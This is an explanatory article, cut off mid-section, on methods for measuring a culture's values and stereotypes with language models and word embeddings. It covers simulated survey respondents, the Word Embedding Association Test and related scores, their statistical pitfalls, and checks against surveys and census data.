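# Using language models to measure a culture's values and biases

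## What does it mean to measure a culture with a language model?

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote for other people. Since the 2010s, sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists have used such models, and the simpler word statistics that came before them, to study what the society that produced the text values and condemns, and which stereotypes circulate in it. Much of the earlier work used word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers. More recent studies put survey questions to chatbots. In both cases, most of the difficulty lies in drawing conclusions about a population from observations of software.

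Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports a survey from early 2025 that asked adults in 25 countries whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In Kenya 30% called it unacceptable, down from 59% in 2013, and in India 65% did, up from 53%. In Sweden the share was 4%. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Kenyans regard divorce and has a language model but no budget for interviews.

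She could collect Kenyan newspapers and web pages and compute how strongly the word "divorce" is associated with words of blame rather than approval. She could ask a chatbot what percentage of Kenyans would choose each of Pew's answers. Or she could tell the chatbot to answer as a Kenyan, say a 34-year-old teacher in Kisumu, and repeat this with other invented Kenyans until she has a thousand answers to count. Researchers call each invented Kenyan a simulated respondent and the whole set a silicon sample. One such study, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), compared English-language models with survey data on divorce, homosexuality and other topics from dozens of countries.

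A word association describes a collection of texts, without asking a model for an opinion. The difference between asking a model what Kenyans think and having it answer as a Kenyan is easier to miss, because both use a chatbot and produce percentages, but the results can differ greatly. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the percentages that three models wrote out for a group with the probabilities the same models gave to each answer when replying. The two methods produced different top answers on 37% of the questions taken from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey.

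A language model that describes a population's answers well may not simulate them well, and vice versa. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) told models to simulate one flip of a biased coin and gave the bias in the prompt. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the stated ones, although the same models could write down the right percentages. Models were also better at describing how a group's opinions were distributed than at producing a set of answers with that distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a test suite for behavioural science, found the same pattern in most general-purpose models. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to show the opposite pattern. For example, Centaur-70B came second at simulating populations and last at describing them.

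Language models can also code texts, which looks similar but is not a measurement of this kind. Social scientists have long coded texts by hand, picking themes and tracking them through the documents. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) describes this as slow work in which two coders find it hard to agree on subtle themes. A model can now do the reading. If a researcher asks it whether each of 5,000 letters to Kenyan newspapers approves of divorce, the letters remain the evidence, and anyone who doubts a label can read the letter. That check isn't possible when the model answers as an invented teacher from Kisumu, because there is no source text to compare the answer with.

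### How the tools work

A word embedding gives every word a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, and places words that occur in similar surroundings close together, even if they don't occur side by side. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up near each other because both appear around "work" and "job". Kozlowski and colleagues explain that embeddings pick up attitudes in the same way. Each time "nurse" shares a context with "she" or "her", training moves its vector slightly towards the feminine end of the space, while "engineer" moves towards "he" and "his". A researcher picks seed words to stand for a group or an idea, such as "she, woman, her", and checks which other words lie near them. The researcher can then compare decades or countries by using embeddings trained on texts from each.

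Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, written p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}), the probability of the i-th piece given all those before it. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit its corpus, the text it learns from. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the prompt, the text a user supplies, as a condition, and the output as a sample from the text that would plausibly follow it. Since most prompts never occurred in the corpus, the model relies on contexts it treats as similar, and so ignores some distinctions.

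The sampling method matters a lot when researchers count a model's answers. If a model gives "unacceptable" a probability of 70% and "acceptable" 30%, random sampling gives a mix of both answers over many runs. Greedy decoding, the common alternative, always picks the most likely continuation, so a thousand runs would in principle all give "unacceptable".

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations, human ratings or other rewards to behave as an assistant. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that tens of thousands of people are employed to rate outputs. Shalizi points out that this kind of training moves the model, to some extent, toward a distribution other than that of the corpus. When a base model completes a sentence about divorce, the result gives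 some indication of how such sentences tend to end, but a chatbot's completion also reflects what raters and their employers preferred.

### From attitudes to a score

Between what Kenyans think and a number on the researcher's screen lie seven links, and something has to hold at each of them.

1. Kenyans must hold attitudes to divorce that are definite enough to measure and that show in what they say.
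2. The Kenyans who write must resemble those who do not, or the researcher must know how they differ. A prolific writer counts again with every text, and people write down what they find worth remarking on.
3. The texts that survive, and that a developer collects, must resemble the texts people wrote. Talk at home leaves no trace, and a collection heavy in English gives too little weight to Kenyans who write in Swahili.
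4. Training must preserve the pattern. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about situations common in their data and least accurate about rare ones, so a Kenyan pattern may blur into one from somewhere with more text.
5. Post-training must leave the pattern alone, or shift it by an amount the researcher can estimate.
6. The prompt must bring out attitudes to divorce in Kenya and not, for instance, the model's habits of tact. Harmless rewording should not change the answer much.
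7. The score must treat the output as the survey treats people, with the same answer options and the same rule for refusals.

Measuring word associations avoids post-training and the prompt, but the choice of seed words causes some of the same problems as prompting. The chatbot methods involve all seven.

A model can also get the right answer from the polls themselves, because Pew's tables are on the web. A model trained on the 2013 results could reproduce the finding that 59% of Kenyans find divorce unacceptable without inferring anything from Kenyan writing. That figure would be right for 2013 but 29 points off for 2025. A match between a model and a published poll is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have absorbed the poll.

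### Reliability, validity and the human benchmarks

In psychology, the construct is what a measurement is meant to capture, here Kenyans' attitude to divorce. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well they capture the construct. A measure must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, told twelve models to answer ten questions from values surveys as a human being, usually an average or typical one. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini) answered 10 every time. This result is very reliable, but it describes those four models and is useless as an estimate of the average human being's view. In Pew's 2025 surveys, 93% of Indonesians and 96% of Nigerians called homosexuality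 morally unacceptable.

Researchers check a score's validity by comparing it with human data, mostly of four kinds. The first is the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981. Its interviewers put the same questions to samples of people in dozens of countries, and many items ask how far something can be justified, from 1 for never to 10 for always. Political scientists combine ten questions from this survey and its European counterpart into the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from concern with survival to self-expression. National opinion polls such as Pew's cover narrower topics, and Pew questioned about 1,000 people in most of its 25 countries. Moral questionnaires ask people directly what they base their moral judgements on. One of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, covers matters such as harm,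 fairness, loyalty and authority. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists it among the instruments that researchers have given to models. The fourth kind comes from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people pair words, on the theory that someone who sorts faster when "woman" shares a key with "family" than with "career" associates women with family.

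None of these is a gold standard. The same person can get a rather different score on a second Implicit Association Test, and psychologists still argue about what the scores predict. Questionnaires depend on people answering candidly. The notes in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) list several smaller problems with the polls. Interviews in some countries have moved from face-to-face to telephone or from telephone to the web, which changes some answers. The answer option was "morally wrong" in the United States and "morally unacceptable" elsewhere. In Israel 19% volunteered that the morality of divorce depends on the situation, an answer that Pew did not record in the United States or Australia. Estimates for small subgroups can also be very uncertain. For the 183 American Jews asked about homosexuality, the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

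The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In the World Values Survey's 2017 American interviews, 3.8% of respondents called divorce never justifiable, according to the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry, *World Values Survey* (2024). About 15% chose a number from 1 to 4, the range that Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts as disapproval for another item on the same scale. Pew found that 23% of Americans call divorce morally wrong. The two surveys are eight years apart, but they also ask different questions, and a model that matched one of these three figures would miss the other two. Researchers need to define "attitude to divorce" more exactly before they can say whether a model has measured it.

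### Is one run one respondent?

If a researcher asks a chatbot to answer as a Kenyan a thousand times, whether she can report a sample size of 1,000 depends on what she takes the model to represent.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats a language model as something like a crowd of speakers. In his idealised picture, each author in a population has beliefs and desires, forms an intention and writes, and the model learns a smoothed version of all the resulting text. To show how this could work, he built a toy case in which equal numbers of three kinds of author write an encyclopedia. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without labelling who wrote what. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted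 the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, and Andreas says the same of language models, attributing beliefs only to the authors they imitate.

On this account, a run can count as a respondent if all the questions come in a single conversation, because a new conversation may draw a different author. The respondent is drawn from the population of writers, in the proportions found in the corpus. Those proportions were correct in the toy encyclopedia, where every article was the same length and there was no post-training. Andreas warns that real models only approximate this picture.

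In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald examine a rival view, which they call bibliotechnism, that a model is more like a library. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because the original author did. On this view, a model's sentences, even new ones, borrow their meaning from human writing in much the same way. If so, a researcher who runs a model a thousand times learns about the human writing the model draws on, and no single answer need correspond to any one person.

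Lederman and Mahowald defend this position for half their paper, then raise a problem for it. When asked to describe a real historical figure under an invented name, GPT-4 produced "Marion Starlight", whose life is recognisably Robespierre's. The name presumably never referred to Robespierre in the training text, so the model can't have borrowed the reference from there. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him, and on some theories of mind that counts as evidence that it has intentions. If models did have beliefs, the thousand runs might be closer to interviewing one respondent a thousand times.

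Libovický cites both papers when he decides to treat each conversation as comparable to one survey participant. The crowd account supports this choice reasonably well, but the library account supports it much less, since a batch of retrieved knowledge has no age or religion and may come from many people at once.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues develop the idea from which bibliotechnism grew, that a large model is a cultural and social technology comparable to print, a market price or a government statistic. It compresses what many people know and do into a usable summary and loses some detail. On this view, each run of the model is a reading of an aggregate. Repeating the run shows more precisely what the summary contains but adds no people to the sample, just as looking up the inflation rate again doesn't add shoppers to the data. This seems the safest default interpretation for a chatbot,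 because it assumes the least about what happens inside a run.

Practice is less settled than any of the three accounts suggests. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) represents a country's population with 60 rows of answers, one for each combination of ten models and six prompts, so the variation between "respondents" comes from the choice of model and prompt. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) drops the metaphors and uses human data to estimate how many real people a model's answers are worth. Its warning about false precision applies whichever account is right. Simulating ten thousand Kenyans reduces the textbook margin of error to about one percentage point, however much the model's answers differ from those of real Kenyans.

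## How does a word embedding give a score for a stereotype?

A researcher computes a score from the angles or distances between word vectors in the embedding, without real or simulated respondents. The score can show, for example, whether "divorce" is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. Studies of stereotypes do the same with first names, occupations or ethnic groups.

Most of these scores rest on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

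cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, two at right angles have a cosine of 0, and two that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with "divorce" at (3, 4), "shame" at (4, 3) and "picnic" at (4, −3). Each has length 5. The cosine of "divorce" and "shame" is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of "divorce" and "picnic" is 0. Making a vector longer without changing its direction leaves its cosines unchanged.

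### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the test that most later work either uses or criticises. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test and treated the cosine between two words as the counterpart of a person's reaction time. The test needs four lists of seed words. Two are target sets, X and Y, such as male and female first names. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as career words and family words. For each target word w, the researcher computes its association:

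s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

This is positive if w lies closer to the career words than to the family words. The test statistic compares the two target sets:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size, d, puts the same comparison on a standard scale:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

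A permutation test gives the p-value. The researcher pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way and recomputes S each time. The p-value is the share of divisions whose S is at least as large as that of the original division. A small p-value means that few arbitrary divisions of the names match career and family as closely as the division into male and female names.

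Suppose two male names have associations of 0.20 and 0.10, and two female names have associations of −0.05 and −0.15. The means are 0.15 and −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The sample standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.155, so d is about 1.61. If every association were ten times smaller, the difference and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller too, and d would still be about 1.61. d therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so even very faint associations can produce a very large d.

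Adding a constant to every association also leaves the score unchanged. If all four associations were 0.30 higher, every name, male or female, would lie closer to the career words, and d would still be 1.61. So a high score linking European-American names with pleasant words doesn't establish that African-American names lie near unpleasant ones. To find that out, a researcher has to look at each set's average association separately.

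The lowest possible p-value depends on the number of words in each set. Four words can be divided into a first pair and a second pair in only six ways. In the example, the real division gives S = 0.50, and the other five give 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 and −0.50. Only one of the six divisions reaches 0.50, so p is 1/6, and it could not be lower however far apart the names were. Three words per set allow 20 divisions, which lowers the minimum p to 0.05, and eight per set allow 12,870.

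According to May and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random divisions instead of counting them all, fitted a normal curve to the results and read p off the curve. In the four-word example, this method gives a p of about 0.05, while counting gives 0.17. May and colleagues found that their data did not always fit a normal curve, so they counted every division when there were 100,000 or fewer.

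With the normal curve, p depends only on d and the total number of target words, n, because the real division lies d × √n / 2 standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For a d of 1.06 with 16 words, that is 2.12 standard deviations, which gives a p of about 0.017. Doubling the length of the lists at the same d would lower p to about 0.001. By the same formula, dividing 16 target words at random gives a d above 0.5 or below −0.5 about a third of the time, although psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect.

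Adding words to the embedding test lowers its p-value, as adding participants does in a human study. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same paper, likens the result to the average association over everyone who wrote the corpus, with no way to observe how those people differ. A p-value of one in ten million is therefore strong evidence about flower names and insect names, but it doesn't measure how many writers prefer flowers.

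### What the test reproduced

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made vectors from GloVe, an algorithm that learns from counts of which words occur near each other. The vectors were trained on 840 billion words of web text. The word lists came from the published human studies, so the researchers could not pick words to suit the result. The result was in the expected direction for all eight Implicit Association Tests for which they found suitable lists.

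| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set | People in the human study | Human d | Embedding d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | about 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
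| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | about 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | about 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The embedding matched people on all eight tests, which is good evidence that ordinary text carries these associations. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the effect sizes in the two columns directly, and the career and family test gave the weakest effect in people but the strongest in the embedding. All eight tests covered well-known associations that people do have, so they could not show how often the method reports an association that people lack.

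They also tested names from a field experiment in which economists sent nearly 5,000 otherwise identical résumés to American employers. Employers were 50% more likely to offer an interview to applicants with European-American names. These names were also closer to pleasant words in the embedding, with a d of 1.50 on one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 on another.

Caliskan and colleagues scored single words to compare the vectors with facts about the world. They measured how much more strongly a word was associated with female than male terms, then divided this by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all those terms. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each job who were women in 2015. For first names that both sexes use, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were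 women in the 1990 census.

These correlations support the method, but they make it harder to say what it measures. An embedding score alone does not show whether "nurse" lies near "she" because writers hold a stereotype about nurses or because most of the nurses they write about are women.

### Relative norm distance and projection

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tried to separate the two explanations, using a different score. They averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "woman" into one vector for women, v_f, and did the same for men, v_m. The relative norm distance compares how far a list of neutral words, such as occupations, lies from each:

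relative norm distance = average over neutral words w of (‖w − v_m‖ − ‖w − v_f‖)

If "nurse" is 1.1 from the men's vector and 0.9 from the women's, it contributes 0.2 to the total, and a positive total means the list as a whole leans towards women. To compare three groups, Garg and colleagues subtracted a word's distance to one group from its average distance to the other two. This method can rank an occupation highly for two groups at once. "Mason" and "photographer", for example, are both among the ten occupations closest to Hispanic surnames and the ten closest to White ones. "Smith" came top of the White list because it is also a common surname, and they left it out of their regressions.

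For one set of occupations, census figures gave the shares of men and women in each job, and American crowd workers rated how strongly people associate the job with men or women. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, and the census shares for 41%. In a regression that included both, only the ratings still predicted the scores. The embedding seems to reflect beliefs about jobs more closely than it reflects who does them, at least to the extent that paid online workers represent American beliefs.

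Kozlowski and colleagues treat gender, class and race as directions in the space. To find the direction for class, they take pairs of opposites such as rich–poor and affluence–poverty, subtract the second vector in each pair from the first, and average the differences:

class axis = (1/N) × sum over the N pairs of (first word − second word)

The score of any other word is its cosine with this axis, after scaling all word vectors to length 1. A positive score means the word is towards the "rich" end of the axis. A word can be scored on several axes, so the method can place opera as both upper-class and white, and jazz as both upper-class and African American.

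They checked the axes against a survey of 398 American online workers, who rated 59 foods, sports, occupations and other items from 0 to 100 on gender, class and race. Depending on the embedding, the correlation between the axis and the ratings was 0.78 to 0.90 for gender and 0.40 to 0.60 for class. For race, it ranged from 0.17 in an embedding trained on books to 0.70 in one trained on news articles. The axes matched the survey best where people saw strong differences. In the news embedding, the race axis ordered every pair of first names as the survey did, but only 52% of the pairs of clothing items, which is close to chance. A correlation of 0.9 for gender therefore doesn't show how well an embedding would recover a subtler attitude, such as disapproval of divorce.

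The three scores are closely related. With one seed word on each side and all vectors scaled to length 1, the association s(w, A, B) is the dot product of w with the difference between the two seed vectors. Projection divides this dot product by the length of the difference vector, and the relative norm distance has the same sign. The scores disagree because of averaging over several words, the lengths of the vectors, and the standardising step that produces d. All three are still in use. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), for instance, applies the association test and relative norm distance to embeddings of emoji with different skin tones.

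### Problems with the formula and the space

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) criticised the association test with two proofs. One concerns vector length, which in GloVe and the common skip-gram version of word2vec depends on how frequent a word is. If the corpus associates a word such as "door" equally with "man" and "woman", its dot products with the two are equal. But the cosine also divides each dot product by the length of the vector for "man" or "woman", so the two cosines match only if "man" and "woman" are equally frequent. The proof assumes that the embedding reproduces the corpus statistics perfectly, which real embeddings do only approximately.

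The other proof covers sets of one word each. With two target words, the standard deviation is half the gap between their associations. Since d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, it is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. (With the sample standard deviation, it is always 1.41 or −1.41.) In the paper's demonstration, "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", and more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a d of 2 and a p-value of 0.

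The p-values in this demonstration are weaker evidence against the test than they seem. Two words can be divided in only two ways, and p was 0 because the formula counted only divisions that scored higher than the real one. If it had also counted ties, as May and colleagues do, p would have been at least 1/2. The problem with d is also less severe with 25 words in each set. But the reversal does not depend on either statistic, since two pairs of words that both seem to mean "male and female" linked "door" to opposite genders.

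As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association. It takes the differences between word pairs such as man–woman, finds the main direction b that they share, and scores a word by the dot product of its vector w with b. Because this keeps the length of w, researchers can compare the score with what the corpus statistics predict. On average, skip-gram made most words no more gendered than they were in the corpus, but it amplified the association for stereotyped words such as "nurse". A researcher who uses such an embedding to measure a stereotype may therefore overstate how strong it was in the text.

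Cosines can also mislead when most vectors lean in the same direction, because any two words will then look similar and differences along that direction will outweigh the rest. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors, which should be near 0. It was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.19 for GloVe and 0.997 for GPT-2, an early language model whose internal vectors can be used in the same way.

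Their remedy is a transformation called whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a word's original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors spread in each direction. The formula centres the vectors and rescales them so that they spread equally in every direction. Ono and colleagues ran the ten standard tests of Caliskan and colleagues on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the score for associating musical instruments, rather than weapons, with pleasantness went from −0.87 to 1.05. Since people reliably prefer instruments to weapons, this suggests that the original result was an artefact of the vectors' geometry.

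Whitening changed the older embeddings less. It altered the significance of one of the ten tests for GloVe and three for word2vec. The GloVe test that changed was the one linking European-American names with pleasantness on the longest list of names, where the effect size d fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The link between male names and careers hardly changed in either embedding, so it looks much more robust than the link between European-American names and pleasantness.

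It is less clear which set of scores to believe. On one benchmark, whitening raised the agreement between GloVe's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.48 to 0.59, which is a reason to prefer the whitened scores. On the same benchmark, it slightly lowered word2vec's agreement, from 0.69 to 0.66. A researcher with no independent reason to prefer one version can report both and treat a result that appears in only one as doubtful. The findings also suggest that the association test is not simply too generous, since whitening uncovered nearly as many associations as it removed.

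### The choice of seed words

The standard list of 25 unpleasant words, as printed by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, includes "abuse", "prison" and "divorce". A researcher who used it to measure attitudes to divorce would be comparing the word partly with itself. That comparison has a cosine of 1 and adds 0.04 to the average similarity with unpleasantness, about as much as the differences that made a door look male or female. The list also reflects the judgement of the American psychologists who compiled it in the 1990s, and whether Kenyans share that judgement is part of what she wants to find out.

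*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and found many such problems. One list for "ugliness" included "fat" and "chubby", and one for domestic work included "mom". In seven of the 18 papers, the researchers re-used lists from earlier work on bias, often on quite different texts. In six of the 18, they borrowed lists from the social sciences, which gives a list some authority but does not show that it suits a new corpus.

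To see how much the choice of words matters, they trained word2vec on several small collections and measured how close different lists of female words were to an average of unpleasant words. One list began "woman, women, she, her", another "lady, nun, heroine, actress". A researcher could have used any of the lists to represent "female". In reviews of romance novels, all the lists gave similar results. In reviews of history books and biographies, the results varied widely, and they varied in a similar way in a large embedding of Google News. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated the work and got most of the same results.

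Antoniak and Mimno also devised a check, called coherence, on whether two lists really are opposites. The researcher computes the axis between the lists, ranks the whole vocabulary along it, and takes the distance between the two lists' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. Career words against family words scored 0.93. A list of Black surnames against a list of White ones scored 0.05, which is unsurprising because "Harris" and "Robinson" were on both. A researcher can't learn much about race from an axis with so little separation, whatever d it produces.

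A low coherence score is a reason to discard an axis, but a high one doesn't prove that the axis has the intended meaning. In one randomly generated comparison, words for distances such as "mile" and "yards" separated perfectly from words such as "example" and "explanation". Someone still has to look at the words at each end and decide whether they represent class, gender or something else.

Using more pairs helps. Kozlowski and colleagues averaged between six and ten pairs for each axis and found that this matched their survey better than any single pair. They point out that a researcher could also weight the pairs to fit survey answers. That would be possible for present-day Kenya, where polls exist, but historical text usually has no survey to fit, and weights learned from today's answers might not suit it. A simpler precaution is to repeat the analysis with several plausible lists of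 pairs and publish all the scores, so that readers can see if, for example, divorce looks blameworthy with one list and neutral with another.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) also objects that word lists are usually small and that many studies include no control words. Controls would help with the divorce example too. If "wedding", "mortgage" and "court" lie as close to the unpleasant words as "divorce" does, the score may reflect the tone of newspaper writing about family law more than attitudes to divorce.

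### Small corpora and repeated training

Two embeddings of the same text will not be identical. Word2vec starts with random numbers and adjusts them during training, and its skip-gram version also draws random words for contrast, so the results vary slightly from run to run. These differences tend to be minor for common words when the text contains billions of words. But if the text is only a few years of one newspaper, a rarer word's position may depend on a handful of articles.

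Studies of a particular culture often have to use small corpora. One of the collections in *Bad Seeds* was 8,888 *New York Times* articles, about 7 million words, whereas the Google News embedding was trained on about 100 billion. A researcher could instead start from a large pretrained model, but Antoniak and Mimno warn that such a model may bring in information from outside the collection. A score meant to measure ideas about divorce in Kenyan newspapers, for example, could partly reflect ideas from other countries.

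Bootstrapping shows how much a score depends on the particular texts in the corpus. Kozlowski and colleagues describe a procedure in which the researcher draws articles at random, replacing each one before the next draw, until she has a new corpus as large as the original. Some articles appear twice and others not at all. She trains an embedding on this corpus, computes the score, and repeats the process 20 times. The second-lowest and second-highest scores form an approximate 90% confidence interval. A 95% interval takes 40 repetitions. If a corpus is too large to retrain on so often, they divide the texts into 20 separate parts, train on each, and adjust for the smaller size. Intervals are wide for words that are rare or used in very different contexts.

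If every repetition also starts from new random numbers, the interval includes the variation between training runs. The method treats the articles as independent, but newspapers reprint agency stories and employ the same columnists for years, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Since every repetition uses the same seed words, the interval doesn't measure how the score would change with another list. Measuring both kinds of uncertainty requires combining the two checks, for example by repeating the bootstrap with each of several lists.

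Reporting this uncertainty is still uncommon, and recent papers present it as an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models that match people with jobs, adds variance estimates to association scores, which earlier studies usually gave as single numbers. *POLAR* (2026) computes an effect size and a p-value for each author, using vectors that represent individual users instead of one embedding for the whole corpus. Scores like these could help a researcher see whether a link between divorce and blame is widespread among Kenyan writers or comes from a few prolific ones.

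## Do embedding scores track real changes and differences in attitudes?

Researchers can't poll the Americans of 1910 about women or Chinese immigrants, but they can train an embedding on books from that time. Embeddings are most useful where there are no surveys, which also makes their results hard to check. Researchers usually test the method on something a census recorded, such as who held which job, before applying it to unrecorded attitudes.

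### A century of American and Japanese text

Garg and colleagues used nine ready-made embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, built from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). According to *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, a later study that used both, Google Books contains about 850 billion words and COHA only 410 million. COHA keeps a steady balance of fiction and non-fiction, while the make-up of Google Books changes over time.

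Garg and colleagues compared the gender score of about 70 occupations with the share of women in each job. The two were correlated in every decade, but only loosely, sharing between 11% and 30% of their variation. Averages across all the occupations matched much better. The average score leaned towards men throughout, but the lean shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered these jobs. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single words, so the trend for a whole list is more reliable than the trend for one word. But matching averages is also an easier test, because any two series that rise for forty years will be correlated.

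Garg and colleagues report that a given score meant roughly the same thing in every decade, but in their regressions, the slope that converts a score into women's share of a job, on a log-odds scale, fell from 47 in 1910 to 22 in 1990. Both regression lines pass roughly through zero, so a score of −0.05 corresponds to about 9% women in 1910 and 25% in 1990. The margins of error are wide, but it seems safer to use such a series to judge the direction of a change than its size.

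The best available check for attitudes was a pair of studies from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated how stereotypically male or female various adjectives are. The embeddings matched these ratings better than chance for 230 adjectives, but in one comparison the two shared only 9% of their variation. The historical findings about adjectives therefore rest on a weak direct check. Those findings suggest a break between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for intelligence became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. Among the adjectives closest to Asian surnames, "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" gave way to "inhibited", "passive" and "complacent".

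The later list is less hostile but still unflattering. *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings from Google Books* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) found something similar for racial, gender, age, class and other groups between 1800 and 1999. According to the summary in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition* (Sakai, Kwak and colleagues, 2025), the traits closest to each group changed a great deal, but how positive or negative they were on average often stayed the same. A score for pleasantness alone would not have shown most of the change.

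Kozlowski and colleagues tracked class in twentieth-century American texts and found slow but persistent shifts in how it relates to gender. Their 2019 published version reports that the main dimensions of class kept much the same relation to one another, except that education became closely tied to affluence. This is plausible because degrees became a route to well-paid work during the century, but their survey of online workers can only validate the most recent part of the series. They also found that "nurse" became less female and "engineer" less male, and that "journalist" crossed from the male side to the female side in the 1950s.

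Japan offers a sharper test because the American-led occupation after 1945 gave women the vote and wrote equality into the constitution within about two years. Sakai and colleagues trained a separate embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999 on word sequences from the National Diet Library's books and magazines, but dropped 1999 because of its poor quality. They scored 85 home words, 551 work words and 35 politics words by their association with men or women. The work and politics words shifted towards men until 1944 and back towards women from 1946, while the home words showed no significant trend in either period.

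The shifts are small in absolute terms. Between 1946 and 1998 the work words moved by about 0.008 on a scale of cosine differences, slightly more than the home words' average lean towards women. The trend for the home words also turned upwards after 1945, at about 40% of the rate for work, but narrowly missed statistical significance. It is therefore safer to say that the home words changed less than to say that they did not change.

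The study's benchmark is also weaker than it looks. Across 18 occupations and all census years, the scores correlated at 0.36 with the share of women in the job. But the list includes both "geisha" and "lawyer", and differences between such jobs could produce the correlation even if no job's score changed as its share of women did. Within single occupations, where the census gave at most nine data points, no correlation was significant.

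The turn at 1945 might reflect new laws, more women in public life or a different way of writing about them, and Sakai and colleagues say embeddings cannot separate these explanations. The prewar drift is just as ambiguous, because censors silenced feminist writers and the state encouraged military and nationalist publishing. Imperial decrees and the nation-state are both on the list of politics words, so more pages about them would make politics look more male even if no reader's opinion changed.

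### Differences between languages and countries

Comparisons between places have a better human benchmark, because volunteers in many countries have taken the Implicit Association Test online. In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used results from 657,335 people in 39 countries who took the version that pairs men and women with career and family. They computed the same association in each country's dominant language, once from film and television subtitles and once from Wikipedia.

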